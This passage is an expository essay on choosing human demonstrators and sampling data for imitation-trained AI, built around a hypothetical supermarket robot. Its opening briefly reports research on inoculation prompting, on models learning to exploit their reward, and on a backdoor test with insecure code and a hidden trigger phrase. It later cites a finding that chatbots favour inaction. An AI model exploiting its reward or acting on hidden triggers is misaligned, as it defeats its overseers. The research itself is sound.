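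*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to make the method more precise by adding the instruction only to mixed examples, while clean examples get neutral or unrelated text or an order to reject the instruction. The aim is to preserve the good traits that the examples also teach. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in training Claude models, and cites evidence that it only partially protects against models learning to exploit their reward during reinforcement learning.

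A developer training a model on written accounts of shopping trips could add "You ignore people who need help" to the accounts in which shoppers do so. She may not even need to find those accounts. In one test by Tan and colleagues, half of the 12,000 examples contained insecure code and a hidden trigger phrase. Adding the same instruction to all the examples, describing bad behaviour in response to an unusual phrase, largely stopped the trigger from working. But someone still has to notice and describe the flaw, which won't happen if nobody thinks it is wrong to ignore a man begging at the shop entrance.

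### Examples written from principles

A developer can also replace human demonstrations with model-written examples. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described an influential version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Training on the rewritten answers is ordinary behavioural cloning, except that the demonstrator is a model following instructions.

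Having a model write the demonstrations largely removes the worry about cost, because new examples don't require more human demonstrators. It also helps with rare and dangerous situations, since a model can write many examples of a stranger collapsing without anyone getting hurt. And a model isn't under the time pressure that can keep a person from stopping to help, so it has no reason to leave the help out of its examples.

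The people who write the principles may also be unrepresentative, and there may be fewer of them than the shoppers they replace. If they write "always help someone who has fallen" but don't think of the man begging at the entrance, the examples may neglect him too. The model that writes the examples can add its own flaws. Cheung and colleagues found that chatbots favoured inaction more than people did, and a model with this bias could write thousands of examples in which the robot does nothing.

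Some AI developers publish their principles and the reasons for them. Teaching a model these reasons could help it handle cases that no one foresaw. A robot trained only on the rule about fallen people may get in the way of a nurse who is already helping. If it has also learned that the rule is meant to make sure the person gets help, it can infer that the nurse needs space. But this gives whoever writes the reasons more influence, because the reasons now shape the robot's behaviour in situations they never discussed. A written reason is at least easier to identify and dispute than a habit hidden in a million recordings.

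### Explicit moral rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) write moral reward functions and train a language model on them by reinforcement learning, without using demonstrations or written examples. The model plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting in any single round, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

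One of their rewards is utilitarian and adds up what both players receive. Another is based on duty and penalises the model for defecting against a player who has just cooperated. The researchers found that such rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the learned strategies carried over to other simple games.

The two rewards can encourage different behaviour. Suppose that two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and that a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. Against a player who always defects, cooperating produces a total of 5 points and defecting a total of 2, so the utilitarian reward is higher for cooperating. The duty-based reward does not penalise defecting, because the other player has not cooperated. A developer must therefore decide before training how the model should treat a player who defects.

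Explicit rewards avoid both the bias of a small group of demonstrators and the lapses of people who act worse than they could. An outsider can also read the reward and see whose ethics it expresses. But rewards are hard to specify for everyday situations, which is what made demonstrations attractive. A Prisoner's Dilemma has two players, two actions and a table of payoffs, whereas in a supermarket somebody would have to decide how many points a frightened child's comfort is worth and whether the people waiting in the queue count as players.

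## What a representative sample of people and situations requires

A developer who cannot write moral rewards for every situation must go back to recording people and decide whom to record. The usual advice is to use a representative sample, but statisticians have long complained that nobody agrees on what the term means. A sampling statistician quoted in the blog post *Emilio Laca writes* (2023) argues that there is no such thing as a representative sample.

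### Miniature, coverage or sound estimates

In the late 1970s, William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller examined how newspapers, scientists and statisticians used the word "representative". *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis* (Ochsner, 2021) reports that they identified nine meanings, found the word was sometimes used only to praise the data, and found more confusion among statisticians than in the newspapers.

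A "representative sample" often means a *miniature* of the population, with every group in its true proportion. If 1% of a town's shoppers use wheelchairs, a miniature of 1,000 shoppers includes ten wheelchair users. No sample can be a miniature in every respect. Ochsner repeats an example in which eight characteristics, such as sex, family size and occupation, produce 57,600 combinations. Including one person for each combination would take nearly four times as many people as there are in all six robot datasets compared earlier.

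Another meaning is *coverage*, which requires some people of every relevant kind, in any proportion. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, suggest measuring it with entropy, which is highest when all groups are the same size. By that measure, the best sample of 1,000 shoppers would include 500 wheelchair users and 500 other people. They also found that, of 108 papers that introduced datasets at a major conference in 2021, 66 appealed to coverage, 15 appealed to the idea of a miniature, and ten claimed their data was representative without justifying it.

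The difference matters for cloning because a clone trained on equal numbers of wheelchair users and other shoppers would give half its weight to the habits of wheelchair users, who make up 1% of the town.

Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, called a sampling method, rather than a sample, representative if it lets the statistician calculate how accurate the results are likely to be, whatever the population is like. Random sampling meets this test. Neyman contrasted it with the work of the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani, who had chosen 29 of Italy's 214 districts to resemble the whole country. The accuracy of their results depended on assumptions that nobody could check without a much larger survey. A developer who picks ten shoppers with the town's average age and income has the same problem, because those shoppers may still be unusually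 kind.

Neyman's definition is the most useful for demonstrations because it allows a developer to record extra people from small groups for coverage and then correct the proportions.

### Giving everyone a known chance of selection

The developer first has to name the target population. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) uses *Middletown*, a famous 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, to show what can go wrong. The *Middletown* researchers wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", but chose one with few Black or foreign-born residents and left Black residents out of their results. Many readers still took the book as a portrait of America.

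The target population for the supermarket robot could be everyone in town, everyone who uses the shop, or every shopping trip. If it is every trip, someone who shops daily counts seven times as much as someone who shops weekly.

The developer then needs a list of the population, or a procedure that reaches all of it. A list of loyalty-card holders would miss customers without a card. She could instead pick hours and entrances at random and invite every fiftieth adult who walks in. Daily shoppers would be seven times as likely to be invited as weekly ones, so if she wants a sample of people rather than visits, she should ask how often they come and give each daily shopper one-seventh the weight of a weekly one.

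Chasalow and Levy explain that people's chances of selection don't have to be equal, but the developer has to know them. For example, she could invite every wheelchair user and only every fiftieth other customer. About a third of those invited would then use wheelchairs. If she counted each of the other customers 50 times as heavily, wheelchair users would again have 1% of the weight in the average, and she would still have enough recordings to study how they behave.

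### People who refuse

Suppose the developer invites 1,000 people, 300 agree, and those 300 stop for 70% of the fallen people they meet. If she knows nothing about the 700 who refused, the rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 21%, if the refusers would never stop, to 91%, if they always would. Any more precise estimate relies on an assumption about those 700 people, whom she has never recorded.

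A higher response rate narrows this range, but Ochsner cites reviews that found response rates to be weak predictors of actual bias. It also matters how much the chance of agreeing varies between people. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, measure this with

R = 1 − 2 × standard deviation of people's chances of taking part

R is 1 if everyone is equally likely to agree. Suppose half the people invited are retired and half are working, and that 45% of the retired people and 15% of the working people agree. The response rate is then 30%, the standard deviation of the probabilities of agreeing is 0.15, and R is 0.7.

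The developer can calculate R only from facts she also knows about the refusers, such as their age. If kinder people within both groups are more willing to take part, she will not see this in R, just as she cannot find the correlation in Meng's identity from her participants alone. She could learn more by offering 50 randomly chosen refusers more money for a single trip. If those who accept behave much worse than the original participants, she has evidence of bias.

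### What weighting can and cannot repair

The 300 people who agreed include 225 retired people and 75 working people, although the town is evenly split between the two groups. Suppose retired people stop for 80% of fallen strangers and working people, who are more often in a hurry, stop for 40%. The demonstrators then stop for 70% on average, compared with 60% for the whole town. Weighting corrects this by giving each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

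| Group | Share of town | Share of demonstrators | Weight | Rate of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | 50% | 75% | 0.67 | 80% |
| Working | 50% | 25% | 2 | 40% |

The weighted average is 60%. To train a clone in the same way, the developer multiplies each record's log π(a | s) by the person's weight and divides by the number of records that person supplied. Without the division, someone who recorded 500 encounters would count 500 times as much as someone who recorded one.

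Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The effective number of people is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 300² / 400 = 225, so the 300 people give as much information as 225 would with equal weights.

If no working people had agreed, weighting could not help, because there would be no records to give extra weight. A group with very few members is almost as bad. If the sample contained 299 retired people and one working person, that person's weight would be 150, and the effective number of people would be only four. The weighted average would be 90% if the working person always stopped and 40% if they never did. That single shopper would therefore determine whether a robot following the most-likely-action rule always stopped or never stopped.

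A real poll had this problem before the 2016 US presidential election. In *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*, Gelman (2016) discusses a 19-year-old Black man in Illinois who supported Donald Trump and whose answers sometimes counted 30 times as much as the average respondent's. His answers alone raised Trump's support among Black voters in the poll above 10%. His effect on the national result was much smaller. The Los Angeles Times, which sponsored the poll, put it at less than a percentage point in many of the weeks when he took part (*No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages*, 2016).

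Pollsters can cap the largest weights, but then the group remains underrepresented. Gelman recommends multilevel regression and poststratification, which estimates how each group behaves partly from similar groups and then combines the estimates in the population's proportions. This reduces the influence of one unusual person. But he warns that the method gives the wrong answer if participants differ from other people with the same demographics. If the working people who volunteer stop 60% of the time but working people in general stop 40% of the time, the weighted average will be 70% instead of 60%.

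A developer should therefore publish the number of demonstrators in each group alongside the weighted results, including the groups with none.

### How many people are enough

To estimate how often people act in a certain way, with 95% confidence of being within a chosen margin, the developer needs

number of people = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

Here p is the true rate. The formula assumes that people are chosen at random and that each contributes one decision. Since p is unknown, planners usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample size. For a margin of 5 percentage points, the developer needs 385 people. The number is about the same for a large town as for a whole country. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

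She can reduce the number by sampling separately within groups (*stratified* sampling), which Neyman recommended for general use. With the retired and working people above, a simple random sample would need 369 people, because the true rate is 60%. A sample with equal numbers from each group would need 308, because the mix of groups would no longer vary by chance. She can also record several decisions from each person. If people's habits vary as much as Anna's and Ben's, 150 people who each make 20 decisions give the same 5-point margin. Collecting that many decisions per person is practical for a common choice, such as whether to give way in a narrow aisle, but not for responding to a fall.

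The required sample grows quickly when the developer wants to describe groups separately. Five age bands in each of four neighbourhoods make 20 groups, and she needs 7,700 people for a 5-point margin in each. If she also divides every group by two sexes and three income levels, she has 120 groups and needs 46,200 people. Of the robot datasets compared earlier, only the one from Amirian and colleagues has enough people for even the 20 groups.

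Even with 7,700 people, on average one of the 20 estimates will be off by more than 5 points, and the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of about 7 points. These figures cover only chance error, not the effect of refusals.

### Sampling situations as well as people

A thousand randomly chosen shoppers can still produce a poor dataset if the developer records them all on quiet Monday mornings. The psychologist Egon Brunswik accused his field of a similar "double standard". As *Keep it real* explains, he objected that psychologists sampled people to generalise to a population but did not sample the situations they put people in. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* adds that researchers following Brunswik must first define the set of situations they want to generalise to.

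For the robot, that set might be everything that happens in the shop's public areas during opening hours over a year. Randomly sampling hours will capture common events, but capturing rare ones takes a lot of data. If a kind of situation arises once in 1,000 decisions, the chance of missing it in n independent decisions is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. The table extends this calculation.

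| Aim, for situations that each arise once in 1,000 decisions | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of at least one example of one kind | 3,000 |
| 95% chance of at least one example of each of 100 kinds | 7,600 |
| About 385 examples of one kind | 385,000 |
| About 385 examples of one kind from each of 20 groups | 7.7 million |

Learning how people generally behave requires the larger samples, because a single example shows only what one person did. If a fall occurs on one shopping trip in 1,000, the developer needs about 385,000 trips to record 385 falls. At the earlier price of $4 a trip, that would cost over $1.5 million, excluding recruitment.

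The decisions also have to be reasonably independent. Three thousand choices by one customer in a shop with dry floors may include no falls, even if falls are common elsewhere.

### What staged scenes lose

Staging or simulating falls is much cheaper than recording real ones. But people may behave differently when they know that nobody is hurt, as described earlier, and staging can also distort the situation itself.

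Experimenters often vary each feature of a scene independently to measure its effect. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, a paper on the medical cases used to test symptom-checking apps, explains that this breaks natural connections, such as the link between old age and the risk of certain diseases. People often decide using only a few cues, so they may choose differently when those cues no longer go together. In a real shop, most people who fall might be elderly, and a young person on the floor might usually be looking at the bottom shelf. If half the staged victims are young, shoppers may respond in ways they would not on an ordinary day. The developer could avoid this by reconstructing accidents drawn at random from the shop's accident log.

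Very unusual scenes may not show how people normally decide. Much research on moral judgment uses trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* discusses the concern that such scenarios prompt unusual strategies instead of the quick judgments people make in daily life. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports mixed evidence on whether people's answers to these dilemmas predict their moral behaviour. It also notes that many of the studies measured each person's answers and behaviour only once, so they may have missed a real connection. A simulated fall in a familiar shop is much closer to ordinary life, but its accuracy still needs testing against real falls.

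Staging also makes rare events more common in the training data. This does no harm if the robot can recognise them, because a clone learns what people do in each situation separately. But the robot without a microphone cannot tell groaning customers from crouching ones. If staging makes groaning customers three times as common as crouching ones, the robot's pooled probability of stopping rises from 45% to 67.5%. Under the most-likely-action rule, it will then stop to help every customer who is only reaching for the bottom shelf. The developer can prevent this by giving staged records less weight, so that falls count only as often as they really happen.

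### Checking what the system has learned

A policy learned from representative data can still be unrepresentative. A robot that always takes the most likely action does every time what most people do, so it no longer reflects how the town behaves. Even a robot that samples its actions can match how often people make each choice but combine those choices in ways that nobody does.

Suppose half the shoppers who help a fallen person take the person's arm at once and stay until an ambulance comes. The other half ask before touching and leave once staff take over. A robot could match the rate of each behaviour by taking the arm half the time and staying half the time, with the two choices made independently. In a quarter of its encounters, it would then take the person's arm without asking and leave before the ambulance came, which no shopper did.

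Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found a similar problem in language models that imitate survey respondents. They tried two ways of making a small model, Phi-3 Mini, answer like members of ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. One was to use versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group, and the other was to tell the model which group to represent. Each version answered 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times.

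The researchers first compared the models' answers with those of real people one question at a time. The fine-tuned versions came closer than the instructed ones for eight of the ten groups. The researchers then examined how answers to different questions were related. For example, groups that place more importance on family might also show more respect for authority. For every pair of questions with ordered answers, they calculated how closely the ten groups' average answers rose and fell together, first in the models and then in real people, and measured how similar the two patterns were.

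| Source of answers | Similarity to the human pattern |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | 0.09 |
| Instructed model | 0.158 |
| Human answers shuffled between groups | about 0 |
| One random half of the human data compared with the other | 0.999 |

The fine-tuned models did better on individual questions but worse on the connections between them, and neither method came close to the human pattern. A developer who checked each question separately would have missed the problem with the connections.

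These figures come from one small model and from averages for only ten groups, so they don't show whether a simulated individual would hold a coherent set of views. Newer evidence is more favourable. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compared several language models with a second sample of 100 real people. The best models scored 0.78 on a measure of how answers correlate, and the people scored 0.73. Matching the spread of answers is a simpler test, but no model scored above 0.90 on it, while the people scored 0.99. A developer should therefore run both tests.

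To test the robot, she could leave all of some demonstrators' records out of its training and compare its behaviour with theirs. Leaving out individual records would be a weaker test, because the robot would already have learned from other records by the same people. She should compare whole encounters as well as single actions, so that she notices if the robot often takes people's arms and then leaves.

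### A plan for six shops

Suppose the developer's robot will work in six supermarkets in one town, and her target population is the adults who enter them during one year. She invites 1,333 customers at random times and entrances, and 400 agree, of whom 300 are retired and 100 are working. Assume that half of the town's customers are retired and half are working, and that all shop equally often. Each demonstrator records 20 trips and also encounters one staged fall, reconstructed from an accident drawn at random from the shops' logs. At the prices given earlier, this costs $192,000 plus the cost of staging the falls.

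Weighting the two groups equally reduces the effective sample size from 400 people to 300. The table shows what the developer could then conclude, assuming a correlation ρ of 0.2 between repeated decisions by the same person.

| Subject | Expected data | What she could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way in an aisle, once per trip | 8,000 decisions | The overall rate, within about 3 points |
| Response to a staged fall | 400 decisions | The overall rate, within about 6 points |
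| Response to a staged fall by working customers | 100 decisions | Their rate, within about 10 points |
| Response to a real fall, one trip in 1,000 | About 8 decisions | Only a very rough rate |
| Conduct of wheelchair users, 1% of customers | About 4 people | Almost nothing about the group |
| Events that occur on one trip in 10,000 | 55% chance of any example | Nothing reliable |

The real falls are only a weak check on the staged ones. If five of the eight shoppers stopped, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 91%. If the developer set aside 80 demonstrators in the same proportions to test the finished robot, their response rate to the staged fall would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so she could detect only large differences between the robot and the town.

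All these margins assume that people who refused behave like participants in the same employment group. If she cannot support that assumption, she should say that the dataset shows only how customers who agreed to wear a camera behave. She could not claim that it represents people who have their groceries delivered, shoppers in other towns or how anyone behaves in a real emergency. Even for the customers it represents, the dataset would record what they usually do, which may not be what the robot should do.

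## Whose conduct should count when people disagree

If the plan for six shops works perfectly and nobody refuses to take part, the developer will know how often the town's customers stop for a fallen person and how often they ignore the man begging at the entrance. She will still have to decide whether her robot should do what they do, and whom it should follow when they behave differently.

### The step from "is" to "ought"

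Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, argue that observing people cannot settle how a machine should behave. They point out that "values" can mean either what people happen to prefer, which we learn by watching them, or ethical principles that someone can defend with reasons. A developer who trains a robot on human behaviour and calls the result ethical confuses the two.

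They rely on the philosopher Daniel Singer's version of a rule of logic, under which no valid argument leads from premises that only describe the world to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Their earlier paper, *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), gives the example of the premise "Few people tell the truth." This doesn't show whether machines should tell the truth. Similarly, the fact that 95 shoppers in 100 ignore the man begging doesn't show that a robot should ignore him. That conclusion needs a second premise, such as "a robot should do what most shoppers do", which is a moral claim.

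The developer could adopt the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson accept that this would complete the argument, but she would then have to explain why machines ought to have them, and she can't do that from facts about how people behave either.

She also can't solve this problem by recording only unbiased people. The same paper cites research showing that people favour their own group and fail to notice wrongdoing when noticing it would cost them money. She would need principles for judging conduct to find demonstrators without these faults, so taking her principles from their conduct would be circular. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly concluded that inferring rewards requires normative assumptions.

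Kim, Hooker and Donaldson still use observation to supply the facts that a principle needs. In some places, drivers think it wrong to join a busy road without waiting for a gap, while in others they expect it and make room. Under a principle of doing the most good overall, a self-driving car should wait in the first kind of place, because pulling out would risk a crash, but perhaps not in the second. A survey of drivers can establish what they expect, but not that avoiding crashes matters.

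Another of their principles is that a person's reasons for acting must still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Suppose a thief steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons stole, the shop would lock its watches away and he could not steal one, so the theft fails the test. Suppose a shopper walks past a fallen person because he expects someone else to help. If everyone walked past for that reason, nobody would help, so walking past also fails the test, no matter how common it is.

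The result of the test depends on how the developer describes the shopper's reasons. "There is a first-aider at every till" passes, because the first-aiders would still be there if all the shoppers walked on. The paper also explains its principles only briefly and does not try to convince readers who reject them, though people who disagree about conduct may disagree about principles too.

### Common practice as evidence

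Common practice may still be evidence of what is right, even if it isn't proof. If most people in many towns help strangers who fall, perhaps they have noticed something about what we owe one another.

Condorcet's jury theorem shows when this reasoning works. If people err independently, as discussed earlier, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right when each person is more likely to act rightly than wrongly, and almost certain to be wrong when each is more likely to act wrongly. The developer therefore needs some reason other than people's behaviour to believe that they are usually right about the question at hand.

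Behaviour is also better evidence of people's moral beliefs when it is inconvenient. Stopping for a fallen stranger takes time, so when 60% of shoppers stop, many of them probably think they should. Ignoring the man at the entrance is convenient, and we would expect most shoppers to do it whether or not they thought it was right. We therefore learn little from it about their moral beliefs, and even less about whether those beliefs are correct.

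### Three roles for a demonstrator

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a language model's answers, and their judgements are used to train it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for these people. In the *extension* role, they apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the *evidence* role, they provide information about something other than the designers' views, such as a fact or a community's opinion. In the *authority* role, they decide, as representatives of the public, how the system should behave, and the designers have a reason to comply even if they disagree.

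Coyne writes about feedback on language models, so applying these roles to demonstrations is an inference. Developers who use demonstrations face similar choices, however, and the table adapts Coyne's recommendations to those choices.

| Role | Whom to record | How to check the recordings | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Faithful deputies, who act as the developer would | Compare them with what she would do | Someone has misunderstood her |
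| Evidence about a fact | Reliable judges, who are likely to know | See whether they agree | Someone is probably wrong |
| Evidence about a community | A cross-section of the community | Check who is in the sample | Customs differ |
| Authority | A random and representative group | Check who is in the sample | The group needs a fair way to decide |

OpenAI has already applied the extension role to demonstrations. When hiring contractors for InstructGPT, it screened applicants for agreement with its researchers, who also scored the answers applicants wrote to sensitive prompts. The researchers said openly that "we are aligning to our preferences". In Anthropic's early work, by contrast, crowdworkers could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and the company did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this approach as evidence.

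The authority role is the hardest to fill with ordinary recordings. Coyne argues that a group of raters can have authority only if it is a random or representative sample of the public, and that the company probably also has to consent to that authority. A random sample of shoppers could meet the first condition. But a shopper who hurries past a stranger isn't deciding how robots should behave, just as a driver who speeds isn't voting for a higher speed limit. For shoppers to act as decision-makers, the developer would have to ask them to show her what the robot should do. Ben would then probably stop, although he usually walks past.

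Combining the roles can go wrong. If the developer invites customers at random and then excludes anyone whose behaviour she dislikes, she has chosen deputies, but she may still tell the town that its own citizens trained the robot. Coyne warns that such a claim can make the company seem less responsible for harm, even though it has kept control.

Coyne recommends choosing a role separately for each kind of question. Whether it is safe to move an injured person is a factual question, so the developer should record people with medical training. Whether it is rude to touch a stranger without asking depends on local custom, so she needs a cross-section of customers. The robot's tone of voice is a matter of style, which the shop can reasonably choose. Reasonable people may never agree on how long other customers should wait while the robot helps someone, so the case for giving authority to the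 public is stronger there. These answers will sometimes conflict, as when the medically safest action is also the rude one. Someone then has to decide which matters more, and the developer has to choose a role for that person too.

### The public, the people affected, experts and exemplars

Recording the general public avoids having to decide in advance who is good. This approach suits questions about custom, but the recordings also include every failing the public shares.

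Demonstrations mostly show the conduct of people who act, even though recording the people the robot affects seems fairer. The man begging may appear in thousands of recordings without ever being a demonstrator. A customer who has fallen before could show the developer how she would have liked someone to approach her. Coyne cites the view that often only people in a particular position can foresee how a decision will harm them. If so, including people in each position matters more here than matching their share of the population. A single wheelchair user may notice that the robot stops where it blocks the ramp, which a thousand other shoppers could miss.

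Experts are an obvious choice for questions of fact. A nurse, for example, knows how to check for concussion. It is less clear that anyone is an expert in behaving well, but researchers have tested the conduct of professional ethicists more directly than that of any other group.

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, eating meat and keeping in touch with one's mother. They could compare some answers with direct evidence of behaviour. The ethicists expressed somewhat stricter moral views. But Schwitzgebel (2011), in an earlier account of the study, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, reported that they did not behave significantly better than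 both other groups on any issue. They also did not consistently live up to their own views more than the others did. Of the three groups, ethicists showed the strongest link between views and behaviour for voting and the weakest for charity.

In one direct test, ethicists were no more likely than other professors to respond to e-mails from students (Miller, 2013, *Ethicists' behavior not more moral, study finds*). Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019) describes a repeat of the survey with 417 German-speaking professors. The ethicists again behaved no better on most issues, although they reported eating less meat.

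*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) concludes from a series of studies that ethicists behave no better, on average, than other professors. This is good evidence against hiring ethics professors as demonstrators on the assumption that they will behave unusually well. It doesn't show that every kind of ethical training is useless, because the studies compare professors only with other professors and don't test people such as nurses or carers, who practise helping others every day.

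A developer could ask ethicists to judge demonstrations instead of recording their own. The system would then learn from the ethicists' views, which are stricter than their habits. But Kim, Hooker and Donaldson cite several studies in which irrelevant factors swayed ethicists' judgements about as much as other people's.

The remaining candidates are moral exemplars, people whom others admire for how they live. Recordings of someone who always stops for strangers would avoid many ordinary lapses. But the developer must already know how to recognise good conduct to choose her, and people who disagree about conduct will often admire different exemplars. An exemplar's virtues may also depend on her circumstances. If she gives her groceries to the man at the entrance, she is being generous with her own food, whereas a robot that copied her would be giving away its customer's food.

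### People and animals who cannot demonstrate

Some of those the robot affects can't demonstrate how it should behave. A baby in a trolley can cry when the robot comes too close, and a guide dog can back away, but neither can show the robot how to behave around them. People not yet born will live with the waste from the shop's packaging, but they have no behaviour to record.

A clone learns to treat these groups as its demonstrators do. Babies may be treated fairly well, since most adults are careful around them, but hens fare worse. Recordings of customers choosing eggs show how they respond to price and size, and a clone will copy those choices regardless of the effect on hens.

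Inverse reinforcement learning could help a little, because a developer can apply it to animals' behaviour as well as people's. If a dog repeatedly takes a longer route to avoid the robot, the developer can infer that the robot's approach bothers the dog. But she can't infer from this how many seconds of a customer's time the dog's comfort is worth.

She could appoint people to act on behalf of those who can't, for example by having parents show the robot how to pass a pram. Parents know a lot about babies and usually care about them. But nobody knows as much about what people will want a century from now, and a farmer who knows hens well may have a financial interest in how other people treat them. Choosing a representative at random from the public wouldn't help much either, because the demonstrations would again reflect how the public already treats hens.

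### Three groups with different customs

The developer's chosen demonstrators may act differently from one another without any of them being wrong. Suppose the town has three groups, each with its own custom for helping someone who has fallen but is awake. The first group, 55% of the population, takes the person's arm at once. The second, 30%, asks before touching, and the remaining 15% fetch a member of staff. Everyone helps the way they would want to be helped.

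A robot that samples from the pooled policy will follow the three customs in those proportions, while one that picks the most likely action will always take the person's arm.

To compare these outcomes, suppose we also know how people in each group would feel about each kind of help, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Group | Takes their arm | Asks first | Fetches staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
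| 30% | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 15% | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The next table shows the average score for each group, assuming people from all groups are equally likely to fall. It also includes two further options for the robot: taking the action with the highest average score, which is to ask first, or following a separate policy for each group.

| Rule | 55% group | 30% group | 15% group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
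| Sample from the pooled policy | 8.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Always take the most likely action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Take the action with the highest average score | 8 | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Separate policy for each group | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Majority rule does worst here, because it ignores how strongly the other 45% object. Asking first is a good compromise, but the developer could not have found it by counting what people do. Demonstrations show each group's first choice, but not that the largest group is nearly as happy with its second. To learn that, the developer would have to ask people about the alternatives or infer the scores from their behaviour in other situations. She would also have to assume that an 8 from one person means the same as an 8 from another, and people who realised how she was using the scores could exaggerate theirs.

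Sampling gives every custom some influence, but it makes each person's treatment a matter of luck. Someone who hates strangers touching her has a 55% chance that the robot will take her arm. That is hard to justify for one encounter, but more attractive across many separate questions, because it prevents the same people from losing every time. Coyne makes a related argument for majority rule, which people have more reason to accept if they can expect to be in the majority on other issues. That argument is weak if the same 45% of the town is outvoted on touching, queueing and noise.

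Separate policies look perfect in the table only because the robot always knows which group the fallen person belongs to. If it had to guess, and each wrong guess picked one of the other two groups at random, it would need to be right about 73% of the time to do better than a robot that always asks first. It would probably have to guess from a person's clothes, skin colour or accent, which many people would find more insulting than the wrong kind of help.

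Separate policies also work only when the groups disagree about how their own members want to be treated. If the custom of the 15% were to leave fallen strangers on the floor, a separate policy would do nothing for a member of that group who had fallen and wanted help. And when two people from different groups need the robot at once, their policies may conflict.

### Learning how groups weigh the same values

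The groups in this example were known in advance. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, describe a method that finds groups from people's choices. It assumes that everyone in a society means roughly the same thing by each value but that people differ in how much importance they give it. For a choice between train journeys, the score of a journey for group g is

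score = w₁ × time efficiency + w₂ × cost efficiency + w₃ × comfort

The weights are positive, add up to 1 and differ between groups. The functions that measure time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort are the same for everybody. The method assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their choices, adjusts each group's weights to fit its new members, and repeats these two steps. It is also designed to keep the groups distinct.

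The researchers tested the method on data from 388 rail travellers in Switzerland, who had each stated a preference between two routes nine times. The model reproduced 80.7% of the average traveller's choices with a single set of weights and 84.5% with three groups. About 262 people gave nearly all the weight to comfort, 88 cared mainly about time and 38 about cost. The method had no information about why people were travelling, yet 23% of the time-conscious group were on business trips, compared with 9% of all travellers. The cost-conscious group included twice the usual share of people going shopping.

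The groups therefore seem to reflect something real, but adding them improved the results only slightly. A model that used neither groups nor named values reproduced 96.4% of the choices. It had more freedom to fit quirks in the data, but the gap suggests that a weighted sum of three values leaves out much of what mattered to these travellers. The researchers, rather than the travellers, also set the shared meanings of the values. For example, they defined a route with fewer changes and more frequent trains as more comfortable. When a route was better in only one of these respects, they let the model rank it either way, which may explain why comfort received so much weight.

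These data were comparisons between two options, not demonstrations. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) also uses comparisons, but extends the method to sequences of actions and learns a policy for each group. In one test, 15 simulated firefighters differed in how they weighed professional caution against saving lives at any cost. In the other, 28 simulated drivers weighed reaching their destination against safety and comfort. The learned groups reproduced 96.8% of the firefighters' preferences and 90.8% of the drivers', compared with 92.2% and 89.0% for an existing method.

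The firefighters had five different sets of weights, and the method usually found four groups. For the drivers, who had 14 sets, it found four to six. Merging similar people keeps the result simple, but some drivers get a policy that only roughly matches their priorities. In some runs, two groups with different weights ended up with the same policy.

A third study, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to learning from demonstrations. The researchers again learned the meaning of each value from comparisons, but then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer one agent's weights from its behaviour. The algorithm adjusts the weights until an agent acting on them would take each action in each situation as often as the observed agent does. The agents were simulated firefighters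 and drivers choosing routes through part of Shanghai. The learned weights predicted at least 99% of the firefighters' preferences between pairs of action sequences and at least 95% of the drivers'.

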